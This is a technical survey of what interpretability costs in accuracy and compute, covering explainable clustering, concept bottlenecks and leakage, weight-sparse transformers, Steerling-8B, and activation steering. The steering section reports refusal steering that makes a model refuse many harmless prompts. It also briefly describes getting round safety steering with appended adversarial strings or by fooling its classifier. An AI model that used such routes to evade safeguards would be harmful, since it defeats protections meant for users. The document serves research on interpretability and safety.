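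Even on tabular data, a constraint lowers accuracy if it prevents the model from representing the pattern that determines the answer. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of a label that is positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. If all four combinations are equally common, an additive model without pair terms can classify at most three correctly, for 75% accuracy. Adding one pair term raises this to 100%.

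*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) found no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on public-policy data, but participants did not find the interpretable models easier to understand than the black boxes.

### A provable price: explainable clustering

For k-medians clustering, mathematicians have calculated how much worse an interpretable solution can be in the worst case. The task is to place k centres among a set of data points so that the total distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. The boundaries between the resulting clusters can depend on every feature at once. An explainable clustering instead uses a decision tree, in which each branch compares one feature with a threshold, such as age over 50, and each of the k leaves is a cluster.

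Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for any k-medians clustering there is an explainable one that costs at most

1 + H₍ₖ₋₁₎ times as much, where H₍ₖ₋₁₎ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1).

For ten clusters, the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/9 is 2.83, so the explainable clustering has a loss at most 3.83 times that of the original.

A simple algorithm builds a tree that achieves this bound on average. It repeatedly picks a random threshold among those that separate some of the remaining centres. The sum in the bound arises, for example, when a point is at distance d from its own centre and at a much larger distance D from nine others, each in a different direction. A random cut separates the point from a given centre with probability proportional to that centre's distance. The first cut therefore separates it from its own centre with probability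 of about d/9D, the next with probability of about d/8D, and so on up to d/D. Separation from its own centre adds about D to the point's distance from its assigned centre, so the expected increase is d(1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1), or 2.83d.

Gupta and colleagues constructed datasets on which every explainable clustering has an objective value nearly ln k times the optimum when k is large, so a better algorithm could not remove the loss. For k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst-case ratio to the optimum grows at least in proportion to k. These are worst cases, and a tree may separate the clusters in a particular dataset with almost no loss. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that interpretability never worsens the result, but not Rudin's claim about typical data.

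### How a concept bottleneck works

Concept bottlenecks are an attempt to give images the meaningful columns that tabular data already has. A network g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ, and a second, usually simpler, model f turns those scores into a predicted label ŷ:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

A concept loss L_c measures how far the scores are from the annotated concepts c, and a label loss L_y measures how far the prediction is from the true label y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

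- **Independent:** g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and f minimises L_y(f(c), y) using the true concepts. A person's corrections then have the effect that f learned to expect, but f gets no practice with g's mistakes.
- **Sequential:** g trains in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores, so it can adapt to the mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_c(g(x), c). A small λ favours accurate labels over accurate concepts.

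They tested these models on knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the models' errors, with a range of two standard deviations over random seeds. The X-ray figures are root mean square errors in the arthritis grade.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
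| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 0.435 ± 0.024 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Ordinary model | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Ordinary model that also learns to predict concepts | 16.2% ± 0.2 | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 points higher than the ordinary model's. It was 3.7 points higher than that of the model in the last row, which is a fairer comparison because that model had the same concept labels.

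On birds, the error rate was 4.4 percentage points lower with joint training than with sequential training. Joint training achieved this by letting the label loss change the concept scores, so the scores may no longer mean only what their names suggest.

### The accuracy ceiling and how leakage breaks it

Concepts limit accuracy whenever they leave the answer open. Suppose that 80% of inputs have concept patterns that fix the label, while the other 20% have patterns whose labels split 70/30. A model that knows only the true concept values can do no better than pick the commoner label each time. Its accuracy cannot exceed

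0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 94%.

In general, the highest accuracy possible when predicting the label from the concepts alone is Σ P(c) · max P(y | c), where the sum is over all concept patterns c and the maximum is over labels y.

Most bottlenecks pass on scores between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no, and these scores can raise accuracy above the limit for yes-or-no concepts. Suppose two species share every annotated concept. The network could learn to score "curved beak" at 0.90 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both scores count as yes, so concept accuracy is perfect, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the network did this for all the ambiguous inputs, accuracy would rise from 94% to 100%, and a person reading "curved beak: yes" could not tell why. This is called leakage, and because of it, a bottleneck that loses little or no accuracy may have failed as an explanation.

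In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its learned score carries more information about the label than its true value does. It also leaks if the score carries extra information about another concept, as when a score for a tumour's grade also reflects how far the cancer has spread. They attribute leakage to missing concepts, weak concept supervision, a final model too simple for the task, and designs that represent each concept by a long list of numbers.

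A common check for leakage is to replace all the predicted concepts with their true values. If accuracy falls, the label predictor f was relying on something other than the concepts' stated meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply for a bottleneck trained without human concept labels and rose for three other designs. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can pass this check and still leak. Leakage scores can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model ECBM scored close to zero because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts.

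### What produces the accuracy on bird photographs?

CUB is the standard benchmark for concept bottlenecks, and its labels make leakage hard to notice. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept label correctly, including leg colour when the legs are out of view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time.

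They then trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs, without the images. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas published bottlenecks exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because only one online worker annotated each photograph and some visible details have no label. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the bottlenecks get their other correct answers.

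Much of the difference came from computing each concept score from the whole image. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Even then, models trained on the species-wide labels often based their scores for the body, wings and tail on the head.

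They also tested a concept embedding model, a popular design that represents each concept by a list of numbers. Blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores showed almost no reason for the change.

A concept bottleneck model can keep most of its accuracy even when its concepts are meaningless. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that a linear classifier applied to k random mixtures of a network's activations approximates the original classifier better as k grows, and matches it once k reaches the number of values in the activation. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) found that random concepts did nearly as well as named ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small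 photographs in 100 classes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also devised a test that exposes such failures. They used artificial images in which shape, colour and texture determine the class, so the correct rule from concepts to class was known. With some concept detectors that had learned from a different kind of image, accuracy was 100% with a trained final layer but fell to 21% when the correct rule replaced that layer. The trained layer had learned to compensate for wrong concept scores.

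### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that banning leakage makes bottlenecks impractical, because real concept lists are almost never complete. With only 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed activations reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

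The hybrid also responded well to human corrections if its training included a penalty for wrong labels when all the concepts had their true values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final layer. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the hybrid and the model without leakage. This shows that both models use the named concepts similarly, but 500 small weights can together have a large influence. The hybrid's explanation is therefore useful but partial, and users need to know how much it leaves out.

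Debot and Marra offer a way to measure this for models with a side channel, a route by which information reaches the final prediction without passing through the concepts. They replace the side channel's output with something that doesn't depend on the input. The share of predictions that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score. With 1,000 test inputs, the inequality they use gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way, although their example gives 2 points. The score does not detect leakage within the concepts.

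Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient. Penalizing this reliance during training sometimes lowered accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the best linear model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The loss was much larger when the task was to add two handwritten digits. The digits determine the answer, but a linear final layer cannot compute it from the concepts, so such models were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

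Some recent papers report no loss of accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) converts a trained black-box model into a concept bottleneck by using an invertible function to map its activations to concept scores, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Because the function is invertible, the scores keep all the information in the activations, whether or not the concept names describe it. The method preserves accuracy by construction, so this result is not evidence that the names are right.

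*AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching a black box on six image datasets using concepts from a sparse autoencoder. On five of the six, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same autoencoder. Fewer concepts are easier to inspect, but someone still has to check that each one matches its label.

### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Because human annotation is expensive, many developers now get concept labels from vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tests how these labels affect concept quality. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck, trained on human or otherwise known labels, with one trained on CLIP's scores. Each figure is an average over five runs, and 1 is a perfect score. Label quality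 is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and concept quality is the AUC.

| Dataset | Labels: ordinary | Labels: CLIP | Concepts: ordinary | Concepts: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 3D shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The concept scores show that CLIP's annotations were not an adequate substitute for people's, although the label scores alone would suggest that they were. Another bottleneck, LaBo, scored only 0.27 on bird labels, but this is not a fair comparison because LaBo was the only one whose image network had not already trained on bird photographs.

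Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a single measure that a model cannot score well on through accuracy alone. It combines accuracy A with sparsity S, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, and precision P, the share of active concepts that are really present:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so one very low value pulls the score down. On CUB, the most accurate model in the main comparison used CLIP's concept scores. It identified 83.2% of the birds, but its precision was only 15%, and its Clarity was 0.33. In two example photographs, about 9% of the 312 attributes were present, so choosing concepts at random would have been only slightly less precise. A model whose concept predictor was trained on human annotations identified 77.5% of the birds with a precision of 54%, and its Clarity was 0.72. Computing Clarity requires reliable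 concept labels for each image, which most datasets lack.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images each and judge whether the model had classified each image correctly. They used the average rating as a measure of trust. Across models, trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and −0.47 with accuracy. Judging by the published p-values, only eight models were compared, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does, or that accuracy is related to trust at all. The ratings also measure how far people believed the models, not how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

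## Language models trained to be interpretable: what they cost

A comparison at a single size is weak evidence of how much a design constraint would harm a larger model's performance. A constraint that does little harm at 10 million parameters might do severe harm at 100 billion, or the reverse. Researchers therefore train constrained and ordinary models at several training budgets and compare how their losses fall as the budget grows.

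### Comparing scaling curves

Researchers usually measure a training budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that the training requires. Each kind of model should have the size that suits its budget, because a constrained model may do best with more parameters and less text than an ordinary one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a budget and train models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that all of them use the same compute.
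2. Plot the loss against the logarithm of the model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best loss for that budget.
3. Repeat this for other budgets and fit a curve such as L = K·C^(−α) to the lowest points.
4. Do the same for the other kind of model and compare the curves.

Suppose ordinary models follow this curve with α = 0.05 and have a loss of 4.00 nats at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, while a constrained model trained with the same compute has a loss of 4.29. An ordinary model could reach 4.29 with a quarter of the compute. The table shows two ways this gap might develop.

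| Training budget (FLOPs) | Ordinary model | Constrained, α = 0.05 | Constrained, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 4.29 (4 times the compute) | 4.29 (4 times) |
| 10²⁰ | 3.18 | 3.41 (4 times) | 3.57 (10 times) |
| 10²⁴ | 2.00 | 2.15 (4 times) | 2.47 (63 times) |

With equal exponents, the constraint wastes three quarters of any compute budget, which some developers might accept, but with the smaller exponent it wastes more than 98% of a large one. The two cases are identical at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and differ by only 0.16 nats at 10²⁰, so noisy experiments over a narrow range may not distinguish them. A claim that the penalty is "fixed" also needs to specify a unit, because in the first case the extra compute stays at a factor of four while the gap in nats roughly halves.

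### Weight-sparse transformers

The softmax linear unit, introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to make transformers more readable by changing only the activation function of their MLP neurons. It makes strongly activated neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes it as increasing the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept, without making the model worse at language modelling. But the neurons kept all their connections, which makes it hard to follow how one affects another.

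In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while restricting the connections themselves. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The next update still applied to every weight, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. They started with a dense network and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but more mildly, allowing a quarter of them at each point to be nonzero.

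To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as individual neurons, and the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect them. They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation over the training data. The finished circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct continuation.

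Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs.

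Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets in a long enough nested list. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### Why weight sparsity is expensive

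A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Inserting an SAE into GPT-4 had the same effect on loss as a tenfold cut in training compute. On the simple curve with α = 0.05, cutting compute by a factor of 100 raises the loss by 26%, and by a factor of 1,000, 41%. Gao and colleagues give the range without fitting separate compute curves for sparse and dense models, so it is not known whether the factor grows with scale. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both its loss and its circuits. But the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

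Researchers who trained language models with mostly zero weights think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model, mainly because of hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A network whose nonzero weights are scattered uses these units inefficiently. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need wiring to carry each weight separately to where it is used, which would leave less room for arithmetic than on a chip for dense networks.

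Training sparse models is inefficient. Calculating an update to the weights means multiplying two dense matrices, even if the network keeps only one weight in 1,000. Many neurons also stop responding to anything during training, which wastes the compute spent on them. Gao and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce this inefficiency, but not to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. Even if computing were cheaper, a complete circuit for a complex behaviour might be too large for anyone to read, and some behaviours may have no simple description.

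The researchers therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. They altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. A sparse model that covered only a few important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, would need less compute than one that covered everything.

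The project's lead author later wrote, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that having to pretrain an interpretable model was a downside of the approach, but a tolerable one because it makes the circuits so clean. Researchers have begun to look for ways to avoid this pretraining, for instance by rewriting each weight matrix of an already trained model as a product of two sparse matrices.

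### Do the small circuits describe the model?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with a mixed result on the third. Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that the model had no reason to contain, one that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

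Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits were wrong on nearly all of these sentences.

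Most of Drori's tests set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's method holds them at their average value. Drori found that zeroing gave smaller circuits but suspects it made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method rather than sparse training, but they cast doubt on the 16-fold figure. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with a pruning method that produces faithful circuits.

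Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these passages to a language model, which wrote short programs to predict where the weight matters. To test a program, the researchers restored the weight only where the program predicted it was needed, and measured how much of the increase in loss this undid. They then restored the weight only where the program predicted it was not needed. A good program should undo close to 100% of the increase in the first test and close to zero in the second.

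Removing one weight from OpenAI's code model raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" eliminated the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else did not reduce the loss.

A weight counted as interpretable if its program undid at least 75% of the damage on the first test and at most 25% on the second. The program could select no more than half of all tokens, which ruled out descriptions like "always". The strictest version of the test also required the result to hold up across ten samples of new text:

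| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one keeps a dense output layer, so it loses less performance than a fully sparse model would. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

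Most weights failed the test, even in the sparse models. Some of them may still have a simple role, because the programs used only a few neighbouring tokens and could not express a condition such as "inside an open string". A description that passes the test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Other designs change how a language model represents words or forms its predictions, but leave its weights dense. Backpack language models give each word several vectors for its different senses. PRISM builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. The largest model of this general kind is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they extended the concept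 bottleneck to language.

A language model tagged 44 million short passages. The tags were then grouped by meaning, and the model named each group. The resulting list of concepts has 33,732 entries, mostly topics, along with some tones and other categories. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts.

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

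h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. The model scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a direction W_y for that token, so the score splits in the same way:

score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

A user can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score. But the parts add up exactly only because ε is defined as the remainder, so they would add up even if the concepts were meaningless.

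To encourage the model to use the concepts, training rewards it for predicting the concept labels, rebuilding h from the concepts, and keeping named and unnamed concepts independent. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual. Madsen and colleagues removed the residual altogether in a smaller model, which forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance fell so much that they put it back. The small loss in performance they report is therefore for a model in which information can bypass the concepts through the residual.

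### Does the module's cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues ran the scaling comparison on ordinary transformers, which predict the next token, and on diffusion transformers, the type used for Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens one block at a time. They trained each kind with and without the concept module, using four compute budgets that spanned three orders of magnitude and four to six model sizes per budget. The budgets included the module's own computation. The table gives the fitted exponents α. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

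| Model | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the concept module's effect as a small, fixed offset. The offset is in the exponents of the curves, so it is not a constant gap in nats or a constant factor in compute. Because it favours the module, the curves, taken literally, imply that models with the module would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

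The concept list is the same length for every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million but only 4% in Steerling-8B. According to the researchers, this hurts the smallest models most and makes the curve look steeper than it would be at larger scales. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty did not grow over the range tested, but they do not reliably show how large it would be in a much larger model.

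The models with the module were also trained on concept labels that the ordinary models did not have. The budget did not include the compute used to produce those labels, which was probably modest. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens would take roughly 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

A curve fitted to the small diffusion models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, but its actual loss was 2.72. Even on a simple curve with an exponent of 0.072, that difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. A prediction error this large could easily hide a modest increase in loss caused by the module.

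Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six models from other developers, released between 2023 and early 2025, that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They don't report the most direct test, which would be to train a second 8-billion-parameter model without the module on the same text and with the same amount of compute. Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, about 11% lower in relative terms than the other models' average of 57.8%. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after all the models had been trained to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaging 45.4%.

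These comparisons cannot isolate the module's effect, because the models also differ in training data, compute and design. One setback was unrelated to the concepts. The team gradually increased the share of tokens that the model had to fill in, a schedule that had looked slightly better in tests at 1 billion parameters. In the full run, the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Further training with a different schedule and better data more than made up the loss, but the episode shows that a small-scale comparison can miss a problem that appears later.

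### How much do the named concepts explain?

Before instruction training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the combined size of the three contributions to a token's score, and the residual accounted for the other 12.4%. Madsen and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the named concepts, so the share that bypasses them is at least 12.4% and could be much larger. For each token, the finished model uses up to 32 named concepts and up to 128 unnamed ones.

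The researchers tested the concept names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages labelled with it and asked nine people to name what the words had in common. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and none in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, eight people rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the names in Guide Labs' list averaged 3.98 and those written by people 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

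This study supports the names as descriptions of the training text. It does not test whether the concepts inside Steerling-8B kept those meanings, and concept scores can carry hidden information in language models, as they can in image classifiers. In the closest check, a language model rated how well the names of a sample of concepts matched the tokens that each concept's direction promoted most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

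This rating and three other measures of interpretability improved as Madsen and colleagues trained models with more compute. Two of the measures were losses that the models were trained to reduce, so some improvement was expected. One of these losses, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 when the team trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions.

### Two constraints with different prices

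The two approaches differ so much in cost largely because OpenAI's method constrains every layer, while Guide Labs' module leaves the transformer dense and reorganises its final activation. They also define interpretability differently. Gao and colleagues count the edges in the smallest circuit that performs a narrow task, while Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts and how well those concepts match their names. Neither group reports the other's measure, so we cannot directly compare how much interpretability each model gains for its cost.

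If a weight-sparse model closes a string with a double quotation mark, a researcher can trace the computation from the opening mark to the output. For the same prediction, Steerling-8B might show that a concept related to programming raised the score of the double mark, but not how the transformer detected that concept or stored which mark opened the string. Steerling-8B's explanation may be enough for a user who wants to know which topics influenced an answer. Someone looking for the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour would need the more detailed kind, which so far exists only for simple tasks in small models.

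## Steering a model and computing explanations: side effects and running costs

Developers who find a meaningful direction in a model's activations can use it to steer the model's behaviour without changing its weights. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. Developers can switch steering off at any time, but while it is on, it can damage abilities that seem unrelated to the feature.

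### How steering works

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation at one layer:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. The remaining layers then run as usual on a′.

If v comes from an SAE, it is the feature's column in the matrix W₂. Contrastive activation addition finds a direction without an SAE. Researchers collect pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that doesn't, and average the differences between their activations:

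v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

With an SAE, developers often clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at a value c for every input. If the SAE had computed a strength of f, and the developers add the SAE's reconstruction error back in, the result is

a′ = a + (c − f)v.

Clamping therefore changes an activation most when the feature was absent. For example, if a maths question would not have activated a refusal feature at all, clamping that feature adds the full cv to the activation.

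To test for side effects, evaluators raise the steering strength, α, in steps from zero. At each step they measure the intended behaviour, general benchmarks, fluency and some unrelated behaviours, and they plot the results against α. The same α can make a large change at one layer and a small one at another, because activations differ in size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's typical length. Evaluators should choose the strength on one set of questions and report results on another, because results on the questions used to pick the best setting will overstate how well it works.

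### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first large test of this kind on a commercial model. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy stayed fairly high on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. The same range held for all 29 features, but the strength values depend on Anthropic's implementation and do not carry over to other models.

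Even within the usable range, steering had effects that the features' names did not suggest. Raising a feature called "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic had named the features after the text that activates them, which does not always predict what they do when amplified.

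The study also found that steering with a "multiple perspectives" feature reduced several kinds of bias without lowering accuracy on the bias test. But the researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which made small losses hard to detect.

### Steering a model to refuse

Steering can be used to make a model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They listed the features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped each one, and chose the feature that most increased refusals of other harmful requests. The table shows the results on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, on MMLU, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

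| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Clamped at 12 only if a classifier calls the prompt unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

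The researchers found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals did not explain its lower scores. On MMLU, it chose option C far too often. The SAE's reconstruction error did not explain the drop either, because the steered runs added that error back, and using the reconstruction without steering gave 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K. Amplifying a feature for philosophy also lowered scores, sometimes by more, so the problem was not specific to refusal. With that feature amplified, the model described Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

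Conditional steering, in the last row, avoided most of the damage by leaving prompts alone when a classifier judged them safe. But the classifier and the test prompts came from the same project, so the classifier may make more mistakes on other prompts. An attacker could also turn off the steering by getting the classifier to judge a harmful prompt safe.

Anthropic had suggested another remedy, multiplying the strength of already active features instead of holding it at a fixed value. When O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the refusal feature's strength by 250, MMLU accuracy fell to 43.7%. On a test that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, wrongful refusals rose from 21.6% to 55.6%. Refusals of harmful questions did not increase.

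Weaker steering worked better against one kind of attack, which appends a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. Clamping two refusal features at 5 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 8.0% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points. But the attack strings were optimised against the unsteered model, and an attacker with access to the steered model could optimise new ones.

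### Reading a dose-response curve

O'Brien and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B at several strengths, with these results for one refusal feature:

| Clamp value | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
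| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

As the clamp gets stronger, the gains in refusals shrink and the benchmark losses grow. Going from no steering to a clamp of 1.5 raises refusals of harmful prompts by 13 points and lowers MMLU by 2.4. Going from 2.0 to 3.0 raises refusals by only 5.7 points, while MMLU falls by 10.3 and GSM8K by 69.5. A developer willing to lose up to 3 points on either benchmark would stop at 1.5, and one willing to lose up to 5 would stop at 2.0.

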